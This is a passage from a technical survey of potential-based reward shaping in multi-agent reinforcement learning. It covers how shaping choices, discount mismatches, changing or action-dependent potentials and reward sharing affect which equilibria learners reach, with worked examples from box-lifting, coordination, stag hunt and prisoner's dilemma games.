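Time limits make this easy to get wrong. Suppose the potential rises by 4 per step, reaching 12 at the box, and the software stops every episode after four actions. The designer sets the potential to zero once the robots have lifted the box, but forgets to do the same when an episode runs out of time. On the fourth action, a robot whose partner lifts gets 10 − 12 = −2 for lifting too, and 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2 for waiting. Waiting is now the best response, so lifting together is no longer an equilibrium.

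*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits the general solution to Grześ (2017), who sets the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agents are in. With this change, a robot that waits on the fourth action gets −12, and lifting is again better by 10, as in the original game.

Giving all final states the same non-zero potential c preserves the agents' incentives only in special cases. If every episode has the same length T, γᵀc is a constant and doesn't affect incentives. If lengths vary and γ is below 1, a positive c rewards the agents for finishing early and a negative c rewards them for delaying.

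The zero rule can make a correct reward look like a bug. In this example, the robot receives a total reward of −2 for the successful lift because it has already received 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8 for walking to the box. The discounted sum of all four rewards is still 7.29.

### When the discount factors differ

The γ in the shaping formula must be the one the learner uses. Designers sometimes leave it out and pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner goes on discounting. The agent then receives Φ(s_t) with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when it enters a state and gives it back with the smaller weight γᵗ when it leaves. With a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to

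−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(s_t),

where the sum runs over all the states between the first and the last. The second term amounts to a small extra reward for every step in a state with a positive potential, so it pays agents to linger where the designer thought the prospects were good.

A robot that waits at the box now loses nothing, whereas the correct formula would subtract 0.9 per step. If the potential at the box is 9, lifting yields 1 and waiting forever yields 0, so lifting is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 10 to 1. If the potential is 12, lifting yields −2, so the best response to a partner that is ready to lift is to wait beside the box forever.

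Most of the experiments in *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) have this mismatch, with a discount factor of 1 in the shaping formula and 0.95 in the learners. Up to eight agents learned to carry items through a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines. The potential rises when an agent finishes a task and falls with time, collisions and other violations of the factory's rules. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal discount factors, but judge the practical effect negligible in their case, based on a fourth scenario in which the learners also used 1 and each episode ended in a state with zero potential.

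That is weak evidence that a mismatch is harmless. The fourth scenario also introduced emergency signals that the agents had to obey, so the discount factor was not the only difference. SAT-MARL also omits the original reward and trains only on potential differences, so there is no original game whose equilibria the mismatch could disturb. If the discount factors matched and the final potential were zero, such a reward would give every joint policy the same return, −Φ(s₀). Any incentive to finish tasks must therefore come from the terms that correct potential-based shaping cancels.

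### Shaping as a set of starting values

For Q-learning with a potential that never changes, shaping is equivalent to filling in the table differently before training. Wiewiora proved this for a single agent in 2003. Take two learners with the same experiences. One starts with table entries Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Write D(s, a) for the total change in an entry since training began. If both learners have the same D so far, the shaped learner's next error is

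r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The other learner has no shaping reward, but its table contributes γΦ(s′) through the next state and −Φ(s) through the current one, so its error is the same. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, the learners rank the actions identically. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing entries, as most exploration rules do.

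Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to any number of agents by including every agent's actions and rewards in the sequence of experiences. Replacing a shaped agent with an unshaped one with matching starting values makes no difference to the other agents. A fixed potential therefore works like an initial belief about which states are good, and experience can later correct that belief. Shaping is still useful because it is hard to give a neural network chosen starting values in every state.

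The equivalence also explains why two potentials that rank the states identically can produce different learning. Suppose the designer subtracts 9 from every potential in the box game except the final one, so that it is −9 at the start and 0 at the box. Standing still at the start now earns 0.9 × (−9) + 9 = 0.9 instead of 0. A step towards the box earns 3.6 instead of 2.7, so its advantage over standing still is unchanged. But subtracting 9 is equivalent to lowering every starting value in the table by 9. If a robot happens to wait first, the entry for waiting rises above the untried ones, and the robot may keep waiting until it explores. The equilibria are the same under both potentials, but the original is a better guide for a learner whose table starts at zero.

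### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, perhaps because a program is estimating it from the agents' experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that the guarantees survive if the shaping reward is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent entered s and t′ the time at which it entered s′. The number the agent gives back on leaving a state must be the one it received on entering. If it is, the sum telescopes as before and the return shifts by −Φ(s₀, t₀).

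A program breaks this rule if it looks up the old state's potential again after an update. Suppose a robot enters the box state when its potential is 9, and an update raises the potential to 10 before the robot leaves. Subtracting 10 instead of 9 makes the robot's shaping reward 1 too low. In general, each visit adds an extra γᵗ[Φ(s_t, t) − Φ(s_t, t + 1)] to the discounted return, so a potential that keeps rising penalises the agents for visiting a state, and one that keeps falling rewards them for it. Storing the potential when the agents enter a state avoids the problem.

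Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge even if its potential never does, which some researchers had thought impossible. They tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential, either between 0 and 50 or, in another version, between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal. On average, the second version rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, agents with either kind of shaping learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. In a two-agent coordination game, agents whose potentials kept changing still converged only to equilibria of the original game.

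Starting values cannot reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because they can include only the potentials that exist before training. Suppose the potential of the next state rises from 6 to 9 before the agent first enters it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped learner's update is larger than that of the learner initialized with the potentials by 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27. This affects only the entry for the action just taken, so the two tables no longer differ by the same amount for every action, and the learners may begin to choose different actions. The difference is temporary for a single agent whose algorithm is guaranteed to converge, but with several agents, a temporary difference in exploration can lead the group to another equilibrium.

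The theorem concerns returns, but the robot's value table can still be misleading during training. At the box, lifting is worth 10 in the original game, and waiting once before lifting is worth 9. Suppose the robot last updated its entry for lifting when the potential was 12 and its entry for waiting when the potential was 9. The entries are then about −2 and 0, so waiting looks better until the robot tries lifting again. A potential that changes faster than the agent revisits its options can therefore disrupt learning even though it does not change the equilibria.

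### Potentials that depend on actions

Designers often know what an agent should do without knowing how good each state is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003 to let the potential depend on the action as well. In the look-ahead form, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but the term that remains is now −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. The shaped action values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add the potential back before comparing them.

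Leaving out this correction can reverse the advice. Suppose the designer recommends lifting at the box by giving it a potential of 2 and every other action a potential of 0. When the partner is ready, the shaped value of lifting is 10 − 2 = 8. Waiting once and then lifting is worth 9, with or without shaping. An agent that compares the uncorrected values prefers to wait. Adding the potentials back gives 10 for lifting and 9 for waiting, so the agent lifts.

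*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term uniform advice for potentials that are the same for every action in a state. These reduce to ordinary potentials and need no correction. The look-back form also avoids the correction in policy-gradient methods. Its shaping reward is

F = Φ(s, a) − γ⁻¹Φ(s₋, a₋),

where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. From the current step onwards, the sum telescopes to −γ⁻¹Φ(s₋, a₋). The agent has already taken that action and can no longer affect it, so the current choice stays unbiased.

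*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) extends look-ahead and look-back advice to several agents with a method called SAM. During centralised training, each agent's potential can depend on the observations and actions of all the agents. SAM adds the potential back in the policy update for look-ahead advice but not for look-back advice. In three simulated tasks with sparse rewards, some cooperative and some competitive, agents trained with SAM learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained on the sparse reward alone. They also did better than agents trained with a method that spreads the sparse reward evenly over the steps of an episode.

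SAM's guarantee is narrower than the theorem for state potentials. The proof assumes that every agent knows the others' actions during training, that the evaluators learn faster than the policies, and that each evaluator is a linear function of fixed features, which excludes ordinary deep networks. Under these assumptions, the learned policies are locally optimal in the original game, meaning that small changes to their parameters bring no improvement. An agent might still gain from a large change of policy, so the learned policies may not form a Nash equilibrium.

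### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Action potentials are still an indirect way to give advice. Suppose an expert recommends the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. When the agent moves from one to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the recommendation has no effect. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to let experts write down any reward R† and have a program find the potential for it.

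In their method, the agent learns a second table of values Φ(s, a) from the negated advice, −R†, at the same time as its main table. The current entries of the second table act as a changing, action-dependent potential. Once they have settled for a fixed policy, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the return shifts only by the initial value Φ₀(s, a). If the second table starts at zero, they concluded, the agent needs no correction and its optimal policy is safe.

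They tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem, a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse over time as they discovered a way to collect it repeatedly. Agents that received it through the learned potential reached the goal sooner than agents without advice.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identifies an error in the proof. The initial value Φ₀ is the right offset only for the first action in the sequence. When an agent reaches a state at time t, its shaped action values are Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the current potential. By then, learning from the advice has given the second table different entries for different actions, which biases the values the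 agent compares.

If the shaping reward equals R† on average, as the method intends, the agent in effect maximises the original reward plus R†. An R† that rewards bad moves can therefore change the optimal policy, as the bicycle bonus did. The grid experiment could not reveal this because the moves it rewarded, right and down, were good ones.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore tested bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid, where the expert gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never converged to the optimal policy, even when the agents explored more. A version that adds the current Φ_t back to the action values did converge. However, when the advice favoured moves towards the goal instead, this corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice steadily lowers the entries in the second table, so the agent adds back a lower number than it subtracted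 earlier, which biases it against the recommended action.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one table from the original reward and another from the negated advice, and chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. The advice then has no direct effect, and the agent acts on values learned from the original reward. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid with bad advice, and it sped up learning when the advice was good. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the best schedule for each case, with C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice, and a designer would not normally know in advance whether an expert's advice is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement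 Learning* (2023) also criticizes fixed schedules because they waste training on bad advice and can drop good advice too soon.

Forbes and colleagues accept the correction, but *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2015 paper as showing that changing potentials can safely incorporate arbitrary rewards. In MARS-RA, a multimodal model compares camera images from pairs of robots to estimate which one is contributing more to the team. The program turns these comparisons into a score for each robot and uses the scores as potentials. The error does not affect this formula, because the potential depends on the state and the time but not on the next action, and it is zero at the end of the episode. The theorem on changing potentials therefore covers MARS-RA without the 2015 result.

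### Turning any bonus into a potential

Exploration bonuses pose a harder problem, because many of them, such as novelty bonuses, depend on the agent's whole history. They can also distract an agent from its task. Forbes and colleagues describe agents that were rewarded for states they could not predict and kept watching a screen of random images.

An account that the agent settles at the end of the episode can turn almost any bonus into potential form. Let Fₙ be the bonus at step n, start with Φ₀ = 0, and set

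Φₙ₊₁ = (Φₙ + Fₙ)/γ.

Then γΦₙ₊₁ − Φₙ = Fₙ, so the agent receives exactly the bonus the designer intended. At the last step the potential drops to zero, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the potential built up so far. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 at each of three steps, the potential grows to 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72. The final penalty of 3.72, discounted over three steps, is 2.71, which equals the discounted sum of the three bonuses.

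Forbes and colleagues used this principle to develop two conversion methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) and the more general reward matching (GRM). They prove that both preserve the optimal policies in tasks that end, and that GRM includes every potential-based shaping reward as a special case. In two grid environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversions prevented agents from settling on a suboptimal policy that the unconverted bonus encouraged. Some conversions also sped up training, and some versions of GRM did better than both PBIM and the unconverted bonus.

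The proofs require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. This rules out most rewards for empowerment, which measure how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. The proofs also assume a single agent, but the same argument holds in a game. Whatever the other agents do, each agent's bonuses and its final deduction cancel over the episode, so they cannot change its best response.

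Cancelling all the shaping bonuses at the end causes practical problems in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1 at each of 100 steps, the final penalty is about 173. An agent that sees only the current state doesn't know how much bonus it has accumulated, so it may find the penalty hard to predict. In a sparse-reward game, the penalty can also arrive on the same step as the team's first win, so the learner sees a large loss when it first succeeds.

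## How shaping decides which equilibrium is reached

Potential-based shaping leaves a game with the same equilibria, but it can change which one a group of learners reaches. Suppose both robots in the box game are at the box, where lifting is the better choice only if the partner lifts more than a third of the time. A robot whose partner lifts 30% of the time learns to lift less, which teaches its partner to lift less too. If the partner lifts 40% of the time, both learn to lift more. A small difference in early behaviour can therefore determine which equilibrium the pair reaches.

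Shaping can cause such a difference. With a potential of 9 at the box, a robot loses 0.9 each time it waits there. Its table entry for waiting falls, so it goes back to its other actions, including lifting. Its partner then learns alongside a robot that lifts more often, which changes what the partner learns even if the designer shapes only the first robot's reward.

A bad potential only slows learning for a single agent whose algorithm is guaranteed to converge, as in the 41-step maze. When several agents learn together, early experience can permanently affect what they learn.

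### A coordination game with a safe option

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in 2011 with a game based on one by Boutilier. Two agents each choose between actions a and b. In the first state, s1, only agent 1's choice matters. If it picks b, the pair goes to s3 and then to s6, where the reward is 9. If it picks a, the pair goes to s2, where both agents choose again. They reach s4 and receive 10 if their actions match, and otherwise reach s5 and receive −10.

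The best equilibria are to go to s2 and both choose a, or both choose b. Taking the safe route is also an equilibrium, because agent 1 may have no reason to trust that their actions will match. If they match with probability q, going to s2 is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which is more than the safe route's 9 only if q is above 0.95. Going to s2 and choosing different actions is never an equilibrium, since either agent could turn −10 into 10 by switching.

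Devlin and Kudenko trained three groups of independent Q-learners with a discount factor of 1. The first group received no shaping. The second received a good potential of 5 at s1, 10 at s2, 15 at s4 and 0 elsewhere. The third received a bad potential, which was the same except that the 15 was at s5 instead of s4. Both potentials pay the agents 5 for moving to s2 and charge them 5 for moving to s3. They differ in the total reward for the choice at s2:

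| Choice at s2 | No shaping | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Different actions | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| Difference | 20 | 35 | 5 |

If the potential drops to zero when the episode ends, the last step subtracts 15 from the reward of a pair in s4 under the good potential, or of a pair in s5 under the bad one. The shaping rewards then add up to −5 on every route.

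Each group trained for 100,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. Unshaped agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time, and agents with the good potential reached it 100% of the time. Agents with the bad potential reached it 0% of the time and settled on the safe route instead. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were already more likely to coordinate than the unshaped agents ever became. Agents with the bad potential took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while unshaped agents took 29,000.

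The last row of the table suggests why. Under the good potential, the difference between matching and not matching is large in the first few tries at s2, so the agents soon learn to match. Under the bad potential, the difference is small at first, so they probably keep choosing different actions for longer, and agent 1 learns that s2 is worth less than 9. Once agent 1 regularly goes to s3, the pair gets little practice at s2. The bad potential therefore led the agents to the safe equilibrium even though it penalized them for moving towards that equilibrium and rewarded them for reaching s5.

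### Bonuses that make miscoordination pay

A fourth group received bonuses that were not potential-based: 5 for entering s1, 10 for entering s2 and 30 for entering s5. The agents kept these bonuses whatever they did next. Every episode starts in s1, so the bonus of 5 makes no difference to their choices. The other rewards add up as follows:

| Route | Original reward | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
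| Safe route | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| s2, same action | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| s2, different actions | −10 | 10 + 30 | 30 |

None of the original equilibria remains. If both agents choose a at s2, either one can gain 10 by switching to b. The safe route is no longer an equilibrium because agent 1 gets at least 20 by going to s2, whatever its partner does. Choosing different actions is now an equilibrium, since an agent that switches drops from 30 to 20. The agents learned to choose different actions, which gives −10 under the original reward, the worst result in the game.

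The comparison with the bad potential was somewhat uneven, because the bonus at s5 was 30 and the potential there was only 15. With a bonus of 15, choosing different actions would have yielded 15 in total, less than the 20 for matching. The bonuses would then have helped, because going to s2 would always beat the safe route and the agents would do best there by matching. The bonus at s5 has to exceed 20 before miscoordination becomes an equilibrium. A potential of 30 at s5 could also lead the agents to choose different actions for a while, but the last step would subtract the 30.

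### Random potentials as a source of exploration

In their 2012 paper on changing potentials, Devlin and Kudenko used the same game with a safe payoff of 5 instead of 9. Unshaped agents reached the best outcome in less than 10% of cases, compared with 72% in the earlier experiment. The lower safe payoff should have made coordination easier, because s2 is now the better choice if the agents match more than 75% of the time.

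The training schedule is a likely reason. Each run lasted only 500 episodes, and the exploration rate started at 30% and shrank by 1% of its value after each episode. Agent 1 therefore makes about 30 random choices at s1 over a whole run, and about half of them lead to s2. A pair that settles on the safe route early has at most about 15 chances to discover that matching gives a higher reward.

In two other groups, each agent received its own new random potential each time it entered a state. In one group, the potentials ranged from 0 to 50 everywhere. In the other, they ranged from 35 to 50 at s5 and from 0 to 15 elsewhere, which favoured miscoordination. Although neither group received useful advice, both found the best equilibrium more often than the unshaped agents did, and neither settled on miscoordination.

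The random potentials probably helped by making the agents explore. Shaping rewards can reach 50 in either direction, far more than the payoffs of 5 and 10, so an agent's preferred action keeps changing and the pair returns to s2 more often. The unshaped agents seem to have needed varied experience more than advice. However, Devlin and Kudenko did not test unshaped agents whose exploration declined more slowly, and those agents might have done as well or better.

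### The same potential with the opposite result

In his thesis, Devlin also tried fixed potentials in the version with a safe payoff of 5. A potential that favoured the safe route, with values of 5, 10 and 15 at s1, s3 and s6, made the agents choose that route every time. The good potential from 2011 again increased coordination. But the bad potential, which had prevented all coordination in 2011, did better on average than the good one.

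Devlin's explanation is that the bad potential still encourages the agents to visit s2, where they have a chance to match. This can explain why the bad potential beat no shaping, but the good potential encourages the same move just as strongly. The equivalence between potentials and starting values suggests a further reason. Under both potentials, each agent's entries for a and b at s2 effectively start at 10. The learning rate was 0.5 and the discount factor was 0.99.

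Suppose the agents choose different actions on their first visit. Under the good potential, each agent's entry for the action it took falls from 10 to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0. On the next visit, each agent switches to its other action, whose entry is still 10, so they fail to match again. After two failures, both of each agent's entries are 0, and the safe route, which is worth about 5, looks better.

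Under the bad potential, s5 starts with a value of 15, which offsets part of the loss. The first failure therefore lowers the entry only to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 + 0.99 × 15 − 10), or about 7.4. After two failures both entries are about 7.4, so s2 still looks better than the safe route and the agents keep going there. A random choice by one of them may then break the pattern. If the safe route were worth 9, as in 2011, a value of 7.4 would not be enough to bring them back to s2.

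This calculation follows only one possible sequence of events, and the two experiments also differed in training length and discount factor. The calculation still shows that a designer cannot judge a potential by the states it favours alone, because its effect also depends on the payoffs of the other equilibria and on how fast the agents learn.

### Shaping one agent to lead another

In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) shaped the rewards of only one of two learners. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player remembers only the previous round, so there are four states.

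They based the potential on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Pavlov is a best response to itself after any possible round, but tit-for-tat isn't. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they then take turns defecting, and the player who was defected against would do better to cooperate than to retaliate.

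With a discount factor of 0.9 and no random moves, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each player. After a round in which their choices differed, two Pavlov players both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. If these values are used as potentials, a player whose partner cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation gets a shaped reward of 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0 for cooperating and 4 + 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −0.8 for defecting. Defecting therefore gives a lower immediate reward than cooperating, even though its unshaped payoff is higher.

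Babes and colleagues used these values as the learner's starting values. They ran 1,000 games of 40,000 rounds for each pairing and averaged each player's reward over the last 5,000 rounds:

| Player | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Median against a player that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
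| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

Shaping mainly improved the worse runs. It barely changed the median and slightly lowered the 75th percentile. Babes and colleagues describe this as consistent cooperation, with rewards of around 3 at every percentile, but 2.25 is well below 3. Tit-for-tat was better at getting the other player to cooperate, but only the shaped learner could learn to take advantage of a player that always cooperates, because experience overrode its initial preference for cooperation.

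For the same reason, the shaped player can lead only if its partner adapts quickly enough. In this experiment, the partner's learning rate was twice the shaped player's. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped player loses its initial preference before the partner has learned to cooperate, and adapts to the partner instead. Babes and colleagues consider this unavoidable for an agent that must be able to both lead and follow.

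An agent's initial beliefs can also influence which equilibrium is reached, even without shaping. Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, simulated a market in which one agent learned a model of how the others responded to it. The market reliably settled down, but the outcome was highly sensitive to the agent's initial beliefs, and the agent could end up worse off than if it had not tried to model the others. Devlin and Kudenko cite this result to explain their own, because a fixed potential works like an initial belief.

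### Robot soccer

Keepaway is part of simulated robot soccer in which a team of keepers tries to keep the ball while a smaller team of takers tries to win it. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) trained takers against keepers with a fixed strategy. One kind of shaping encouraged the takers to spread out, another encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark opponents, and a third combined the two.

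Devlin and colleagues chose two graphs for their short paper to illustrate the benefits of shaping. In both, takers with shaping needed less training to reach a stable joint policy than takers without it. With three takers against four keepers on a 50 × 50 metre pitch, they also won the ball sooner at the end of training.

Devlin's thesis includes less favourable results. With two takers against three keepers on a 40 × 40 metre pitch, the shaped takers did better at first, but the unshaped ones caught up after two hours of training and were significantly better after eight. On smaller pitches, shaping made no significant difference. With four takers against five keepers, the takers that Devlin encouraged to spread out did best. Assigning roles worked less well in the larger teams, because takers in the marking role kept switching from one opponent to another.

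Devlin concludes that shaping led the teams to different joint policies, some better and some worse. But the game is too large for anyone to list its equilibria, and the learners used approximate values, so some teams may not have reached an equilibrium. The shaping reward may also have been flawed. The discount factor was 1, so any potential left at the end of an episode counts in full, and Devlin does not say whether the soccer program set it to zero. If it did not, the takers received an extra reward for being far apart when the episode ended, and the guarantee does not apply.

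The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Devlin also had two agents learn to reach separate goals on a small grid, using a potential that increased as an agent got closer to its goal. Shaping made independent Q-learners learn faster, but they ended up equally good without it. With the same settings, agents that learned values for joint actions found a good policy only with shaping. After Devlin adjusted the settings so that these agents could learn without shaping, the shaped agents still ended up with a significantly better policy.

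### Evidence from larger games and deep networks

Evidence from deep networks is much less direct. *ARMS* compares its learned shaping reward with potential-based shaping and with no shaping, using several learning algorithms on sparse-reward tasks. It reports that more exploration makes agents less likely to settle early on poor behaviour. This agrees with the random-potential experiment, but poor behaviour in a large task need not be an equilibrium.

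Policy-gradient methods converge if they start close enough to a stable equilibrium, but that does not determine which equilibrium they reach. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* adds a correction for how the other agents will learn, which under certain conditions makes the agents more likely to enter the region around a chosen equilibrium. The correction must then fade out, because a permanent one may change where learning converges. This is opponent shaping and adds no reward, but it relies on the same idea of influencing the agents early without changing the equilibria themselves.

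*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) provides theoretical support from games with a single state. In its model, players occasionally test whether their beliefs about the others still fit, and how readily they explore depends on their current payoffs. The paper finds that this exploration behaviour determines which equilibrium they reach in the long run.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms, in single-agent experiments with deep networks on two standard control tasks, that adding the same constant to all the potentials can make shaping more effective. The benefit depends on the network's initial values, so the same potential may encourage exploration with one network and discourage it with another. With several agents, this could change which equilibrium they reach as well as how fast they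 learn.

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves equilibria holds for games of any size, and *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on it for image-based potentials. But the success rates of 72%, 100% and 0% come from one small game with particular settings. Even changing the payoff and training schedule reversed the effect of the bad potential, so there is little reason to expect similar numbers from a deep network.

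Nash-Q computes equilibria explicitly, but small errors in its estimates can change which one it selects, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Independent learners that use neural networks may not reach a Nash equilibrium at all.

D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that we should not generally expect standard decentralised algorithms to find the usual equilibria of stochastic games, because these are too hard to compute. They prove that two such algorithms approach a weaker kind of equilibrium. Devlin argues that potential-based shaping preserves any property that depends only on differences between expected returns, so it may also preserve weaker equilibria. But a weaker definition generally allows more outcomes, so shaping has more room to influence which one is reached.

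Bahrpeyma warns that arbitrary shaping rewards for individual agents may stabilise undesirable conventions, and recommends evaluating multi-agent shaping separately from single-agent shaping. A useful test would be to train deep networks many times in a game with known equilibria and count how often they reach each one, because average reward could easily hide the difference. In the 2011 game, agents that coordinate 72% of the time and otherwise take the safe route earn 9.72 on average, close to the 10 earned by agents that always coordinate.

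## Sharing rewards between agents and the new games it creates

A designer who wants agents to cooperate can pay each of them for the rewards of the others. With two agents, agent i then learns from

rᵢ′ = rᵢ + w·rⱼ,

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the original rewards and the sharing weight w sets how much the partner's reward counts. At w = 0 the agents are selfish. At w = 1 each counts its partner's reward as fully as its own, which this section calls full sharing. Researchers often call agents that share in this way prosocial.

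The shaping reward w·rⱼ is not potential-based. Agent i's expected return becomes Vᵢ + wVⱼ, and its policy usually affects Vⱼ, so sharing can change its best response. If the two agents always receive the same reward, best responses stay the same because sharing only multiplies that reward by 1 + w. If their rewards are exactly opposed, full sharing (w = 1) cancels them and leaves no learning signal, which is why competing teams share rewards only among their own members. Most games lie between these extremes, and the effect depends on their payoffs.

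### A stag hunt that keeps both equilibria

Suppose two agents get 4 each for hunting together, a lone hunter gets 0, and an agent that plays safe gets 3 whatever its partner does. With sharing, an agent learns from these rewards:

| Agent's choice | Partner hunts | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 4 + 4w | 3w |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 + 3w |

If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is better when

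p(4 + 4w) + (1 − p)·3w > 3p + (1 − p)(3 + 3w),

which simplifies to p > 3 / (4(1 + w)). A selfish agent therefore needs to be 75% confident that its partner will hunt, and a fully sharing agent needs only 37.5%. Both equilibria survive. At w = 1, hunting beside a hunter brings 8 instead of 3, and playing safe beside a safe partner brings 6 instead of 3.

A sharing agent needs less confidence that its partner will hunt, because it shares the loss if it leaves its partner to hunt alone. This matters most early in training. A partner that chooses at random hunts half the time, which is often enough to make hunting worthwhile for a sharing agent but not for a selfish one.

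The box game works the same way. With full sharing, lifting is the better choice when the partner's chance of lifting is above one sixth, rather than one third. If the partner picks among its four actions at random, lifting now averages 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5 = 1.25. Not lifting averages −1.25, because the robot shares the penalty when its partner lifts alone.

In some stag hunts, sharing removes the bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents that both play safe get only 1 each, while a safe agent beside a hunter still gets 3. At w = 1, an agent whose partner plays safe gets 2 for playing safe but 3 for hunting, because the partner then gets 3. Hunting together is then the only equilibrium.

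### A prisoner's dilemma with lopsided equilibria

In a prisoner's dilemma, let each agent get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Sharing changes an agent's rewards to:

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating is the better response to a defector when w exceeds 1/4, but to a cooperator only when w exceeds 2/3. Defection is therefore best below 1/4 and cooperation is best above 2/3, whatever the partner does.

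Between these values, each agent's best response is the opposite of the other's action. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one agent defects and exploits the other's cooperation, and a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. At w = 0.5, the exploited agent learns from a reward of 2.5 and would get only 1.5 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating, even though under the original rewards it gets 0 and its partner gets 5.

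Raising w from 0 to 0.5 can produce an outcome that nobody intended and that was not an equilibrium of the original game, even though a designer might expect somewhat more cooperation from both agents. The group's total rises from 2 to 5, so anyone who watches only the total would see a success and miss that one agent is worse off than when both defected.

The order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 4 and mutual defection gives each agent 2, cooperating with a cooperator is better above w = 1/3, but cooperating with a defector is better only above w = 1. Between these thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which many experiments use, both thresholds are 1/2. Cooperation then becomes the better choice against cooperators and defectors at the same point, so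 tests with these payoffs cannot reveal the lopsided equilibria.

In the stag hunt, sharing rewards helps the agents find an equilibrium that the original game already had. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium only while rewards are shared, which matters to a designer who plans to stop sharing them later.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) objects that added social rewards often have no stated source, and that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt them. It proposes contracts in which agents hand over a fixed part of their actual rewards. If each of two agents keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, their incentives are the same as under a sharing weight of w = (1 − s)/s. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the threshold for w is 2/3, cooperation is the best choice in every case only if agents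 keep at most 60% of their rewards.

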